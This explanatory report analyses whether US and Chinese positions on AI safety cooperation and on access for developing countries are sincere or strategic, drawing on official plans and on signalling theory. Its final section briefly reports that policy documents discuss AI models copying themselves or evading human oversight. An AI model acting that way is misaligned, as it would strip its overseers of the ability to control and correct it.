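# Strategic motives behind government positions on AI safety cooperation and access for developing countries

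## What governments say about AI safety and access, and what they could gain

Governments take public positions on whether states should work together to reduce the dangers of artificial intelligence (AI), and on how much access countries that do not build advanced AI should have to it. Some of these positions come from real concern, others from a wish for power, markets or votes, and many probably from both.

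In November 2026, the leaders of APEC, a forum of Pacific Rim economies, met in Shenzhen, China. China's president, Xi Jinping, told the US president, Donald Trump, that their countries should coordinate against AI's safety risks and "ensure that AI always remains under human control", according to China's official summary of their meeting, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026). Trump told the assembled leaders that AI had "some bad elements" but that his government opposed "any form of robust regulation" that would stifle it, according to IANS's *Trump opposes AI curbs at APEC, acknowledges risks* (2026).

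Xi and Trump could each have meant what they said, but a leader acting only in his country's interest would have said the same. Xi spoke as a leader would if he feared losing control of powerful machines. But he also governs a country that US export controls (legal limits on selling chips, equipment or models abroad) keep from the best AI chips, and talks about shared danger are a good place to ask for relief. Trump spoke as a leader would if he thought rules hold back useful inventions, but he also governs the country that leads in AI, which has the most to lose from rules that bind everybody.

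### Safety cooperation and access

AI safety cooperation is joint work by governments to reduce the risks of advanced AI. It ranges from talks and shared tests of models to binding limits on what anyone may build. The United States and China have so far agreed to measures near the modest end of that range. *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026) describes the two main ones, a regular dialogue and a communication channel for AI incidents, both dating from September 2026. The White House fact sheet on the deal does not define an incident.

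Access is a country's practical ability to use AI. Obtaining a model is sometimes the easy part, since anyone with a decent internet connection can download an open-weight model (one whose trained parameters are public) and then run and modify it. Running that model for a national health service also takes chips, data centres, electricity, data in the local languages and engineers to maintain it. So governments also promise capacity-building, meaning training, equipment and advice that help a country develop and govern AI itself. These promises mostly go to the Global South, the usual diplomatic name for developing countries as a group.

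Safety and access keep coming up together because they concern the same things, such as chips and models, although governments could in principle negotiate them separately. A country that limits chip sales as a security measure also denies buyers access. Open-weight models are about the most generous form of access, but nobody can recall one if it turns out to be dangerous. Even a measure against one country can affect others. Business Standard's *Trump warns against robust regulations that would 'stifle' AI industry* (2026) noted that, days before Trump spoke in Shenzhen, his government moved to stop several countries from giving Chinese companies remote use of advanced chips. A government that had hoped to rent out its data centres to Chinese customers now has a stake in the US-China security dispute.

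Governments' bargaining positions depend on whether they have advanced AI models and chips. States that have them want assurance that others will not misuse the technology, or want to keep their advantage. The remaining states want a share. Each side has something to trade, which encourages issue linkage, where agreement on one matter depends on a concession on another, such as safety talks in exchange for chip sales. China is in both groups, because its companies give away strong models worldwide while its government asks another country for chips.

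### Where governments stood in December 2026

China's government asks for both safety cooperation and wider access, and presents them as one cause. Its stated reasons are that AI endangers everyone and that every country has an equal right to develop it. In July 2026 it issued a new action plan covering eight areas, including data, computing power and open-source development, to close what Shanghai Municipal Government's *China to step up global cooperation on AI* (2026) called the "global intelligence divide". The World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO), which China had proposed, was founded in Shanghai the same month. Chinese officials are also open about their economic aims. IANS reported that Xi, speaking in Shenzhen, described the digital economy and AI as engines of growth and announced $20 million for APEC cooperation.

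The US government is willing to discuss AI but rejects global rules for it. Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, wrote in September 2026 that the country was committed to dialogue on "super intelligence", the administration's preferred name for AI, but rejected "a globalist scheme of control". Stan reports that US officials have also asked the G20 group of the largest economies to leave AI ungoverned. The administration argues that regulation would stifle a technology that Trump calls "almost completely good" and let China overtake the US. Even so, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent announced after Shenzhen that Trump and Xi had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

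The European Union has the most extensive AI law. Its AI Act of 2024 places binding duties on companies that sell AI in Europe, with extra duties for the most capable general-purpose models. The Act's stated purposes are to protect health, safety and fundamental rights and to keep the single market working. *China's Perspectives on Global AI Governance* (2025), a Singaporean briefing paper, describes the EU as concentrating on regulation at the Paris AI summit of February 2025, while the US delegation stressed freedom to develop AI. The EU's International Digital Strategy of 2025 offers partner countries investment packages that include European technology. The United Kingdom has no general AI statute, but it hosted the first AI safety summit, at Bletchley Park in 2023, and funds an AI Security Institute that tests advanced models. British ministers cite national security and crime as reasons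 for the institute's work, and economic growth as the reason for regulating companies lightly.

India's government presents safety mostly as a condition for using AI. Its AI governance guidelines of November 2025 list "innovation over restraint" among their principles. When it hosted the AI summit that followed the one in Paris, in New Delhi in February 2026, it focused on development and a fair spread of AI's benefits. Indian officials say that a country with more than a billion people and urgent needs in farming, health and schooling cannot wait for the technology or depend on a few foreign suppliers for it.

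India is also a member of the Group of 77, a coalition of more than 130 developing countries that negotiates as a bloc at the United Nations, usually together with China. In the group's main text on technology, the Havana Declaration of September 2023, members reject technological monopolies and call for technology transfer and finance. They base their case on fairness, arguing that they had little say in building AI systems but will live with the consequences. Because members range from Gulf monarchies with enormous data centres to countries without reliable electricity, they tend to settle on a position they can all sign, which is more access. Basu (2026), in *China's Pivot on Global AI*, an essay for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, finds that developing countries are wary of ideological quarrels and willing to deal with China, the EU and the United States.

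### The programme documents

China's current programme dates from October 2023, when Xi launched the Global AI Governance Initiative at a Beijing forum of the Belt and Road, China's overseas infrastructure programme (Digital Watch, *China launches global AI governance initiative*). The text, published by China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs as *Global AI Governance Initiative* (2023), already contains nearly everything that came later. On safety, it calls for testing according to risk level, human control at all times and a "prudent and responsible attitude" to military AI. On access, it asserts that all countries have equal rights to develop and use AI, whatever their size or social system, and it supports discussions at the UN on a new international institution. It also opposes "technological monopolies and unilateral coercive measures". The US Commerce Department had tightened its limits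 on chip sales to China the day before the launch, so both governments would have understood that phrase as a reference to those limits.

Then, in July 2025, both governments published full plans within three days of each other.

The first sentence of the White House's *America's AI Action Plan*, published on 23 July 2025, describes "a race to achieve global dominance". The plan treats safety mainly as a national task. In the full text, reproduced in AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), the administration admits that developers often cannot explain why a model produced a particular output, and it orders research on interpretability (understanding a model's inner workings) and control. It assigns the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, an office in the Commerce Department, to test whether advanced models could help with cyberattacks or with chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. Because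 American models lead, the administration expects their dangers to show what adversaries will soon have. The only joint safety work with other countries that the plan covers at any length is in biology, where the administration wants allies to adopt screening against the synthesis of dangerous pathogens.

Under the heading "Counter Chinese Influence in International Governance Bodies", the administration complains that too many efforts at the UN, the G7, the G20 and elsewhere have pushed burdensome regulation or vague codes of conduct, or have let Chinese companies shape standards for facial recognition. On access, it offers the complete American package of chips, models, software, applications and standards to "all countries willing to join America's AI alliance", with public lenders such as the Export-Import Bank helping to arrange the deals. It says openly that countries that cannot buy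 American technology will buy from rivals and come to depend on them. It pairs this offer with tighter enforcement of chip controls, possible location checks on the chips, and secondary tariffs as a tool against allies that sell China what American firms may not.

Premier Li Qiang presented the *Global AI Governance Action Plan* (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2025) in Shanghai on 26 July. The tenth of its thirteen points, on safety, covers risk assessment, a system for testing models, shared information about threats, emergency response, and more research on interpretability. An American official could accept most of these measures, but the two countries disagree over who should do the work. Under the Chinese plan, governments share it internationally, while the American plan keeps it largely at home.

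In point 11, China's government calls the UN "the main channel" for governing AI and backs two new UN bodies, a scientific panel and a regular global dialogue. Several other points concern access. The government wants to help the Global South build computing infrastructure (point 4), to spread open-source technology (point 5), and to set up joint laboratories, training programmes and shared datasets (point 12). It also wants to "reduce and remove technology barriers" (point 2), a phrase that covers US chip controls without naming them.

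The Chinese plan is much more generous in tone than the American one, and on paper it doesn't require countries to be allies. It is also vaguer. Most of its sentences begin with "we need to" or a similar phrase, and it contains no sum of money, no deadline, and no binding limit on Chinese developers. Its list of help for poor countries includes trade fairs, which it calls "supply-demand matchmaking events for the AI industry". The American plan specifies no sum for developing countries either, but it at least states its commercial aim openly.

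### What a government could gain

Almost any position on AI safety or access can benefit the government that holds it. Eight kinds of benefit come up often, and several can motivate a single statement.

- Slowing a rival. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, chief executive of the American AI company Anthropic, called for slower AI development worldwide and, in the same essay, for continued chip restrictions on China. The state-run newspaper Global Times answered that the proposal was "packed with containment provisions", as ABC News' *A global AI safety strategy depends on US-China cooperation* (2026) reported. Amodei is not a government, but Chinese officials bring the same suspicion to American ones.
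- Keeping a lead. Trump has said repeatedly that the nation that leads in AI "wins", and ABC News reports that he resists regulation on the ground that it could put China ahead.
- Selling technology. At the New Delhi summit the White House adviser Sriram Krishnan said, in a remark that Basu quotes, "We want to make sure the world uses the American AI stack", meaning everything from the chips upward.
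- Setting standards. A country whose technical rules become the world's rules spares its own firms the cost of adapting. The introduction to the US plan, in the annotated version CNAS's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025), has it that whoever owns the largest AI ecosystem will set the standards. In point 4 of its own plan, China's government proposes a unified standard system for computing power.
- Winning UN votes. Basu expects Chinese diplomats to use WAICO to build agreement among its members first and then to coordinate their positions at the United Nations.
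- Easing export controls. After Trump's visit to China in May 2026, CSIS's *Unpacking President Trump's Visit to China* (2026), from a Washington think tank, judged that the Chinese leadership wanted to forestall new US tariffs and export controls. A calmer relationship, with AI talks in it, serves that end.
- Prestige. As US officials pull back from international bodies on technology, Basu argues, China's leaders are keen to be seen leading.
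- Pleasing voters or firms at home. The US plan starts with deregulation, and one of its first actions is to ask businesses and the public which federal rules hinder AI.

The evidence in this list is much better for American aims than for Chinese ones. The evidence for American aims comes from Krishnan's own statement and the text of the US plan. Basu and the CSIS analysts inferred Chinese leaders' aims from what those leaders did, and Chinese leaders seldom publish such aims. American policy therefore looks more self-interested than Chinese policy to anyone who reads only official documents. It may be, or American officials may just state their aims more openly.

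### Sincere and strategic positions

A government can gain from a position without holding it for that reason. A doctor earns money by treating the sick but may also want them to get well. A position is sincere if the government would hold it even without gaining power, markets or standing, and strategic if the government holds it because of such gains and would drop it without them.

Xi's call for human control of AI is sincere if Chinese officials would still want to work with American ones on keeping AI controllable even if the United States lifted every restriction on chips and no developing country's opinion of China depended on what Xi said about AI. If they would lose interest, the call is strategic. A government that gives two reasons for one policy may hold only one of them sincerely. If China fell ten years behind in AI, Trump's argument that regulation would hand China the lead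 would no longer apply, but his argument that regulation stifles a mostly good technology still would.

"Gains" here means power, markets and standing. It excludes safety, although a government benefits when its own population escapes a disaster. A government that wants cooperation purely out of fear for its own citizens is selfish in a sense, but its position is sincere, because the fear is about AI and would remain even if cooperation brought no commercial or diplomatic advantage. A position's sincerity does not determine whether it is wise, since officials can sincerely believe something foolish about AI and can make a good proposal in order to sell chips.

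Most real positions probably have mixed motives. Sometimes only part of a position would survive if the gain disappeared. A government might keep supporting safety talks regardless of what it gained, but pay for training courses abroad only while these brought orders for its companies. In other cases, either concern about safety or the prospect of gain would be enough to sustain the position. Both presidents have reason to fear a war that a machine starts by mistake, and both like to come home from a summit with a result. Bessent counted the agreement on military AI among the major achievements of Trump's trip. The agreement might well stand without this political credit, so it would count as sincere even though the credit was real. Evidence that a government is motivated by gain therefore does not by itself show that it is insincere.

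Officials in the same government can also have different aims. In the same November week that Bessent announced the agreement on military AI, the Commerce Department tightened China's access to advanced chips. AsiaOne reported that Bessent had voiced differences between his department's view of chip restrictions and that of Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, then played them down by saying that all officials followed the president's instructions. Responsibilities are divided in China too. The foreign ministry published the 2025 plan, while the July 2026 plan came from several departments, including the National Development and Reform Commission, the state's economic planner. A diplomat in such a government may endorse a text out of worry about runaway AI, while a planner endorses it with export orders in mind. Whether the position would survive without the gain then depends on whether the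 officials who care about safety would still win the argument inside their own government once their colleagues had lost their reason to go along.

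## When a government's statement tells us anything: the theory of signals

A government's position is sincere if the government would keep it even if it gained nothing from it. Nobody can test this on China or the United States by removing the gains. Outsiders see only what governments say and do while the gains are still on offer, so they have to infer the motive. Economists and political scientists have studied this kind of problem since the 1970s under the name of signalling. Their central idea is that saying or doing something is evidence of sincerity only if a sincere government would be more likely to do it than a strategic one.

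The models assign each sender a single type, whereas real governments have mixed motives. The types are still useful because they show which kinds of behaviour could distinguish one motive from another.

### Cheap talk

A statement is cheap talk if making it places no direct burden on the speaker, whether or not it is true. Most summit speeches come close. Such statements can still matter, because listeners act on what they hear and their actions can help or hurt the speaker. Farrell and Rabin (1996), in *Cheap Talk*, call it a verbal confusion to conclude that cheap talk is worthless.

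In their example, Sally is applying to a company with two vacancies, one demanding and one easy. Only she knows how able she is. If she is able, the easy job would bore her, and if she isn't, the demanding one would wear her out. She tells the company the truth and the company believes her, because a lie would land her in the wrong job. But if the demanding job paid much better, she would want it either way. She would then claim to be able whether or not she was, and the company would learn nothing from the claim. Wolitzky (2024), in *Lecture 4* of a game theory course at MIT, gives the general rule that talk conveys nothing if the two sides' interests are directly opposed, or if the speaker always wants the same response.

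A government that says it is worried about AI wants others to believe it whatever its real motive, just as Sally wants the better-paid job whatever her ability. Others therefore learn almost nothing from such a general statement, though they can learn a lot from a narrow warning. If British testers find that terrorists could use a certain model to make a pathogen, they want other governments to know, since an epidemic would not stop at the border. The warning is less convincing if the model comes from a competitor's company. The United States and China could use their channel for AI incidents to exchange warnings like this even if neither trusts the other's motives. The channel would be less useful for telling the other side that an attack was an accident, because a deliberate attacker would say the same thing.

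The two sides' interests often overlap only in part. Sobel and Crawford (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, showed that a speaker in this position can still convey something true, but only in coarse categories. Suppose a government privately knows how dangerous a new AI system is, on a scale from 0 to 1, with every value equally likely. A second government will match its precautions to its best guess of the danger. The first government would like those precautions to be 0.1 higher than the danger warrants, perhaps because the extra precautions would slow a competitor down. The first government can't credibly report an exact figure, because it would add a little, the listener would subtract a little, and so on without end.

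In the standard textbook model, the government can credibly report only whether the danger is above or below 0.3. When the danger is exactly 0.3, the government wants precautions of 0.4. Reporting "low" would lead to precautions of 0.15, the middle of the lower range, and reporting "high" would lead to 0.65, the middle of the upper range. Both are 0.25 away from what the government wants, so it is indifferent between them. At every other level of danger, it prefers the honest report. If it wanted to exaggerate by 0.25 or more, it could not credibly report anything about the danger.

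Crawford and Sobel show more generally that messages become more informative as the two sides' preferences become more similar. Officials in Washington should therefore learn more from a British warning about AI than from a Chinese warning in the same words, even if both are true.

Theory also allows a worse outcome, which game theorists call a babbling equilibrium. The listener ignores everything the speaker says, so the speaker has no reason to say anything informative, and the listener is then right to ignore it. This is always possible, but Farrell and Rabin doubt that people with a common language behave that way. People start from the ordinary meaning of the words and then ask, "Why would she want me to think that?", which is also a good question to ask about a government communiqué.

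### Costly signals

Where talk fails, a government can back its words with something expensive. But the expense has to fall more heavily on the insincere. Let *G* be what a government gains from being believed, *c*(sincere) what the signal costs a sincere government, and *c*(insincere) what it costs an insincere one. The signal separates the two if

*c*(sincere) < *G* < *c*(insincere).

Suppose a government proposes that all countries stop some dangerous line of AI research, and would gain 10 units of benefit if others believed it was sincere. It could convince them by inviting foreign inspectors into its laboratories. A sincere government would lose 6 units by exposing some commercial secrets. An insincere one would lose 14, because it would also have to give up the research it had meant to continue. Inviting inspectors would therefore leave the sincere government 4 units better off and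 the insincere one 4 units worse off, so only the sincere one would do it.

Inviting inspectors is informative because inspections cost the two governments different amounts. If inspections cost each government 8, both would invite the inspectors, and if they cost each 12, neither would. Yoder (2026) points out in *Reassurance versus coercive bargaining* that a credible signal needn't cost an honest sender anything, as long as it would be costly for a dishonest one.

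*Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (Fearon 1997) describes two ways leaders can make their signals credible. They can tie their hands, by making a commitment that voters and other domestic audiences will punish them for breaking, or sink costs, by spending money in advance, for instance on mobilising troops. In Fearon's models, leaders never bluff with either kind of signal, and they do better on average by tying their hands, even though this creates a greater risk of war. Fearon was puzzled that the logic against bluffing fails in some real crises.

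Fearon's two mechanisms differ in two respects, when the price falls due and whether it depends on the sender's later conduct. Quek (2020), in *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms*, noticed that two yes-or-no properties give four combinations, so that two mechanisms were missing. CSET, a technology policy centre at Georgetown University, supplied AI examples of all four in its 2023 report *Decoding Intentions*:

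- Tied hands: the government pays later, and only if it breaks its word. It might publicly commit itself to testing AI models, or vote for a text in an international body, and critics could then hold a retreat against it.
- Sunk costs: the government pays now, whatever it does afterwards. It might build large testing facilities, or require developers to license and register their algorithms.
- Installment costs: the government pays later, whatever it does. It might sign up to years of verification, or to tools that keep account of how data centres use AI chips.
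- Reducible costs: the government pays now but recovers some of the price if it keeps its word. It might invest in more interpretable AI models. If it then supervises AI closely, it gets some value back, because such models are easier to supervise.

Real signals usually mix these. Quek's example is an American nuclear base abroad, which costs money to build (a sunk cost) and more every year to run (an installment cost).

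Some of the AI examples would do little to distinguish sincere governments from strategic ones. A testing centre also helps a country's army and exporters, so a strategic government might build the same one. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) raises a similar doubt about funding research on making AI models follow written rules. Developers and governments want that research anyway, so the spending may reveal little unless it comes with a public pledge.

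Observers may also overlook a real cost. In 2017, Quek ran experiments with 1,707 American adults. Each read about a country that threatened war over a piece of territory and bore a cost of 0, 2 or 10, on a scale up to 10, in one of the four ways. They then judged how likely the country was to carry out its threat. For sunk, tied-hands and installment costs, a cost of 2 made the threat no more credible than a cost of 0, and only a cost of 10 made it clearly more credible. Reducible costs made the threat more credible even at 2. A government that makes a small sacrifice for AI safety may therefore seem no more credible than one that makes none. But Quek measured whether people believed a signal, not whether they were right to, and the signals were threats rather than offers of cooperation.

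AI adds a further complication because companies do much of the work. CSET's *Summary of Decoding Intentions* notes that some signals are unintentional and that companies may think about costs differently from governments. If a Chinese company gives its model away to win customers, foreigners may mistake this for a signal from the Chinese government.

### How far a belief should move

In the inspection example, a government's choice settles whether it is sincere. In reality, some sincere governments refuse burdens like inspection and some strategic ones accept them, so a government's behavior only makes sincerity more or less likely. Bayes' rule measures by how much. The new odds that a government is sincere equal the old odds multiplied by the share of sincere governments that would behave as this one did, divided by the share of strategic governments that would. All the percentages that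 follow are illustrative, since nobody has measured the real ones.

Suppose an analyst thinks there is a 50% chance that a government is sincere, and the government then gives a speech about the dangers of AI. If 95% of sincere governments and 90% of strategic ones would give such a speech, the analyst's estimate should rise to about 51%. If the government instead does something costly that 60% of sincere governments and 15% of strategic ones would do, the estimate should rise to 80%, because sincere governments are four times as likely to do it. If the government passes up a chance to do the costly thing, as 40% of sincere governments and 85% of strategic ones would, the estimate should fall to about 32%.

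Refusing to give the speech would also be informative, because almost every government gives it. Only 5% of sincere governments and 10% of strategic ones would refuse, so our belief that the government is sincere would fall to about 33%, nearly as far as when a government skips the costly act. Repeating the speech adds very little information, because whatever led a government to give the first one will usually lead it to give the next nine.

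The conclusion also depends on the analyst's initial estimate. An analyst who begins at 20% reaches only 50% after the same costly act that took the first analyst to 80%. American and Chinese officials could therefore agree on how much a government gave up in a concession and how rare such a concession was, and still reach different conclusions about that government.

### Leaders and followers

A state that is behind in AI gains from limits on the leader. If every country has to stop at the same level of capability, the leader gives up an advantage, while the follower gives up only capabilities it doesn't yet have. A follower would call for restraint whether or not it feared AI, so the call is weak evidence of its motives. The same is true of its calls for the leader to share technology. China's appeals for safety cooperation and fewer technology barriers fall into this category, though that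 doesn't make them insincere.

When a leader refuses limits, as Trump did in Shenzhen, the motive is just as ambiguous. The leader may want to protect their country's lead, or may sincerely believe that limits would do more harm than good or that rivals would cheat.

Positions that run against a state's interest are better evidence of its intentions. A leader that offers to restrain itself gives up an existing advantage, and a follower that accepts limits on its own developers gives up its chance of catching up. Similarly, Yoder argues that an arms control agreement is a credible sign of good intentions only if it favours the other side, because a hostile government would also sign an agreement that favoured itself and use the relative gain later.

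Offers of restraint still need a close look, because their terms may not require the country making them to change its plans. A leader might propose that all countries freeze their AI at today's level, which would make its lead permanent. A follower might renounce training runs for which it lacks the chips anyway. A change in rank can also be informative. If a country that called for restraint while it was behind still calls for it after taking the lead, observers get something close to a natural experiment on whether its position depended on being behind.

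### Why reassurance is hard

Much of the theory of costly signals grew out of military crises, in which a government wants to look tough. A government that proposes cooperation on AI safety usually wants to look harmless, which Yoder argues is harder to do convincingly.

Shifts in power are one reason a government's statements are hard to trust. A rising state has good reason to cooperate while it is weak, because open hostility would provoke stronger states into holding it back, but that reason fades once it is strong. Peaceful and hostile rising states therefore behave alike at first, and the hostile ones have an incentive to misrepresent their aims. Yoder notes that in the early 2000s China had done little to challenge the American-led order, but American observers knew that even a hostile China would have behaved that way during its rise. In AI, China and the United States each have reason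 to discount promises that the other would have to keep after becoming much stronger. China's overall power has grown for decades, and the United States could pull far ahead if its lead in AI widened.

Reassurance is also risky for honest senders. A leader who really intends to fight loses nothing by threatening war in public, since he never expects to back down. A leader who really intends peace often has to prove it by making his country more vulnerable, both to the country he is reassuring and to third countries. An honest government that opened its AI laboratories to a rival's inspectors would risk spies stealing its models. Many honest governments would therefore hold back, and observers who treat that as proof of bad faith will misjudge them. Suppose only 20% of sincere governments would take such a step, against 5% of strategic ones. Taking it still raises an observer's belief that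 a government is sincere from 50% to 80%, because the ratio is still 4 to 1, but failing to take it lowers that belief only to about 46%.

Leaders also cannot easily bind themselves to a promise of friendliness, because voters tend to punish them more for backing down than for being too hard on a rival. Some experiments that Yoder cites found no penalty for breaking a reassuring promise. An American president who abandoned an AI agreement with China might well gain votes.

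Honest states may also hold back because another state is already doing the work. Yoder's example is the United States in the late nineteenth century, which kept its tariffs high while Britain upheld an open world economy. The British could not tell whether the Americans opposed free trade in principle or were just benefiting from Britain's efforts to maintain it. Likewise, a government that spends nothing on AI safety research may think the research is very important but be happy to let the Americans and British fund it.

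Finally, outsiders often can't tell which issue motivates an act. Washington may restrict chips because it fears AI weapons or because it wants to win a trade contest, and Beijing has to guess. A government with hostile aims will encourage the more innocent reading. Yoder claims that these obstacles make reassurance harder than making threats, but not impossible.

### Promising restraint before gaining power

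Patell and Guest, who work at two AI policy institutes, asked how American leaders could show in advance that they would not use AI to threaten other countries' existence. If the United States seemed about to build AI powerful enough to dominate every other country, rivals might attack first out of fear for their survival, even if such dominance later proved technically impossible.

Spending money, whether up front or in later payments, does little to show that a government is sincere. An aggressive government gains more from being trusted than a sincere one does, because trust buys it time to become dominant. On the scale of the earlier figures, being believed might be worth 10 to a sincere government but 30 to an aggressive one, so the aggressive government would pay the 14 meant to deter it. If both face the same price, any price high enough to deter the aggressive government would also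 deter the sincere one.

A public pledge can hold an aggressive government back only if the penalty for breaking it exceeds what that government would gain from domination. Ordinary political embarrassment is far too small a penalty, and a state that dominated the world would have little need for other countries' good opinion. In the basic version of Patell and Guest's formal model, if the penalty is large enough, peaceful and aggressive governments both make the pledge and keep it. Cooperation then works and the rival is safe, but the rival learns nothing about which kind of government it is dealing with.

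Patell and Guest see more promise in reducible costs, such as assets in escrow. The United States could keep many of its AI chips in a country outside its control and use them remotely, knowing that the host could seize or destroy them if the United States broke its word. The right amount is hard to set, because a sum that is enormous today might be trivial for a country that AI had made vastly richer. An aggressive and powerful United States might also take the chips back. Patell and Guest say this idea is far outside what American officials would now consider.

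The nearer-term proposals are milder. The government could get respect for other countries' sovereignty written into the documents that define how AI models should behave, appoint officials with a record of restraint, and give Congress more control over first strikes. Any one of these measures would probably be inadequate, but several together might reassure other countries. They would also have to last when officials change their minds or leave, because a promise that is sincere this year may not bind the people in office in ten years. Private assurances are cheap talk, but regular diplomacy still helps a little because it lets rivals see whether American aims stay the same.

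Patell and Guest conclude that restraint is very hard to prove to a rival who is certain that the United States will become dominant and that it wants to use its dominance. Real rivals are unsure of both, so they may need only enough reassurance to make war seem worse than waiting.

### Treaties and selection

Signing a treaty, and even keeping it, may demand little of a government. *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News for Cooperation?* (Downs, Rocke and Barsoom, 1996) explains why. Other scholars had found that states mostly keep their treaties with very little enforcement, and had concluded that enforcement hardly matters. Downs and colleagues replied that states choose which treaties to make, and that most treaties require only modest changes from what the members would have done anyway. They compared this to school orchestras that rehearse less after budget cuts but still make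 few mistakes, perhaps because they have switched to easier pieces.

They therefore propose judging a treaty by its depth of cooperation, meaning how far it requires states to depart from what they would have done without it. Deeper treaties create more temptation to cheat and need stronger punishments. In their worked example, two countries start with tariffs of 100%. A treaty that cuts tariffs by 5% holds if a cheat faces two rounds of retaliation. Even permanent retaliation can't sustain a cut of more than about 37%. An AI agreement with no means of enforcement is thus likely to be shallow or fragile.

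If the American and Chinese armed forces already meant to keep humans involved in military decisions, their compliance with an agreement to do so is not evidence of sincerity. Similarly, a country without AI developers gives up nothing when it signs limits on advanced models. But applying this test requires estimating what a government would have done without the treaty, and Downs and colleagues concede that such estimates are crude.

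Human rights treaties give a longer record of mixed motives. Some governments ratify sincerely, because they value the treaty and expect to comply. Others ratify strategically, hoping for credit or at least a pause in criticism. Some governments that agree with a treaty never ratify it, perhaps because their legislature won't let them. Ratification alone therefore doesn't show whether a government is sincere. But Simmons, in *Mobilizing for Human Rights*, found that governments do not typically ratify in the hope of escaping pressure to comply, and that ratification improves practices on average. One reason is that courts and campaigners at home can use a treaty even if the government ratified it strategically. AI safety agreements may have weaker domestic support, because most people they protect will never know it, whereas political prisoners and their lawyers know that a human rights treaty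 protects them.

### Paying for influence

A critic could accept this and still object that what a government gives up for a policy shows how strongly it wants something, but not what it wants. A state that builds data centres at a loss across a continent is clearly serious, but its aim may be to give poor people access to AI or to make the continent's governments feel obliged to it.

The objection is right, so the theory cannot treat every large expense as proof of good faith. Suppose 30% of sincere governments would pay for those data centres, but 60% of strategic ones would, because they value the influence more than the money. An observer who initially thought a government was 50% likely to be sincere should then lower that estimate to about 33% after seeing the data centres built.

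A government reveals most about its motives when it gives up power, markets or standing, because these are what a strategic government wants. Spending money is a poor test of motive because money can buy all three. A government gives up more of them if it pays into a fund that hides the donor's name, helps a country that votes against it, or lets foreign inspectors examine its best models.

Even when a government makes a sacrifice, a sceptic can say that it is trying to build a reputation for generosity, and sometimes that will be true. But a sceptic who would explain every possible sacrifice this way is not making a testable prediction. The same applies to an admirer who would excuse every failure to make a sacrifice. Both should have to say beforehand how they expect a sincere government to act differently from a strategic one.

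### Predictions for each type of government

The table lists the kinds of evidence that sincere and strategic governments tend to leave. These tendencies have many innocent exceptions. For example, a sincere donor may avoid the neediest countries because they lack the electricity to run a data centre. A government can also be sincere about safety and strategic about access, or the reverse, so the two need to be judged separately. A strategic government can also copy the behaviour in the sincere column wherever that is easy. Wording is the easiest to copy, and the hardest is restraining its own companies or giving up a customer.

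| Evidence | A sincere government would tend to | A strategic government would tend to |
|---|---|---|
| Wording | Describe specific dangers, including those from its own developers, and say much the same to every audience | Dwell on the dangers that rivals create, and change its emphasis with the audience or with its own rank in AI |
| Votes and memberships | Support texts that would limit its own conduct, even if a rival proposed them | Support texts that limit mainly others, and decide according to who proposed them |
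| Rules at home | Hold its own companies and agencies to the standards it recommends abroad, and accept some lost growth | Exempt its leading companies and its military, or regulate mainly where the burden falls on foreigners |
| Negotiation | Keep safety talks going through quarrels over trade, and accept checks on its own compliance | Offer safety talks in exchange for chips or tariff relief, suspend them to punish the other side, and prefer announcements to checks |
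| Allocation of access | Help where the need is greatest and the country can use the help, and leave recipients free to change suppliers | Favour countries with useful votes, markets or resources, and tie the help to its own suppliers |

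## What the wording reveals, between audiences and over time

Observers can learn very little from a single speech about the dangers of AI, because sincere and strategic governments would both give it. They can learn more from several statements by the same government, so analysts look for mismatches between audiences and over time.

An analyst can compare what a government tells foreigners with what it tells its own regulators, officials and party members. Officials who really feared losing control of AI would raise it with the people best placed to act on it, most of whom are in their own country. If a government raises the fear only in speeches to foreigners, it probably wants something from them.

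A mismatch between what a government tells different audiences is stronger evidence about its motives than a match. Suppose, again with made-up figures, that 90% of sincere governments and 60% of strategic ones tell every audience the same thing. An analyst who starts out 50% confident that a government is sincere should rise to 60% after a match and fall to 20% after a mismatch. A match is even weaker evidence in China, where Communist Party officials learn to repeat approved phrases, so even a strategic government would find consistency easy. American officials often contradict each other in public, so a mismatch is weaker evidence in the United States.

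An analyst can compare what a government said before and after its interests changed. If China called for restraint while it was behind in AI and stopped once it caught up, the call was probably strategic. Continuing would suggest sincerity, but only if catching up had given China a reason to stop. The comparison is also reliable only if little else changed in the meantime. Diplomats often copy last year's text, so a government may repeat a position after its reasons for it have gone.

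### Two collections of texts

Siddiqui, Ibrahim and six colleagues (2025) made the more systematic collection for *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance*. They read 44 documents, 30 Chinese and 14 American, in the original languages. They marked all 430 passages about a risk of AI or a way of governing it, and sorted them into categories adapted from AGORA, an archive of AI laws and policies. Two of the researchers then independently graded how far the countries agreed on each topic. Agreement was "strong" if most of the material showed the same understanding, "moderate" if there were also clear differences, and "weak" if most of it pointed to different understandings. The researchers settled disagreements between coders by discussion and did not calculate how often the coders had agreed.

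The two countries agreed at least moderately on seven of the eight risks, all except privacy. They agreed strongly only on systems that are unreliable or that give users too little information about how they work, which are ordinary product safety concerns. Agreement was weaker on the dangers common in summit speeches. American documents addressed whether a model would help someone build a chemical or biological weapon. A state-linked Chinese think tank also tested models for hazardous chemicals, but treated them as a type of illegal content, alongside gambling and pornography. Siddiqui and colleagues found some Chinese concern about models that copy themselves or evade human oversight, but far more discussion of these risks in the United States. An early 2024 draft of one Chinese security standard mentioned AI-designed chemical and biological weapons, but the drafters later removed the passage.

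Siddiqui and colleagues excluded international declarations from their study because they wanted to know what each country tells its own people. Their results can therefore be compared with what the same countries tell international audiences, which is useful for judging motives.

The sample has problems, though. Companies wrote 13 of the 30 Chinese documents. On the American side, 161 of the 189 passages came from the executive branch, many of them from President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI. Trump had revoked that order before publication, so the study's account of American policy was already out of date.

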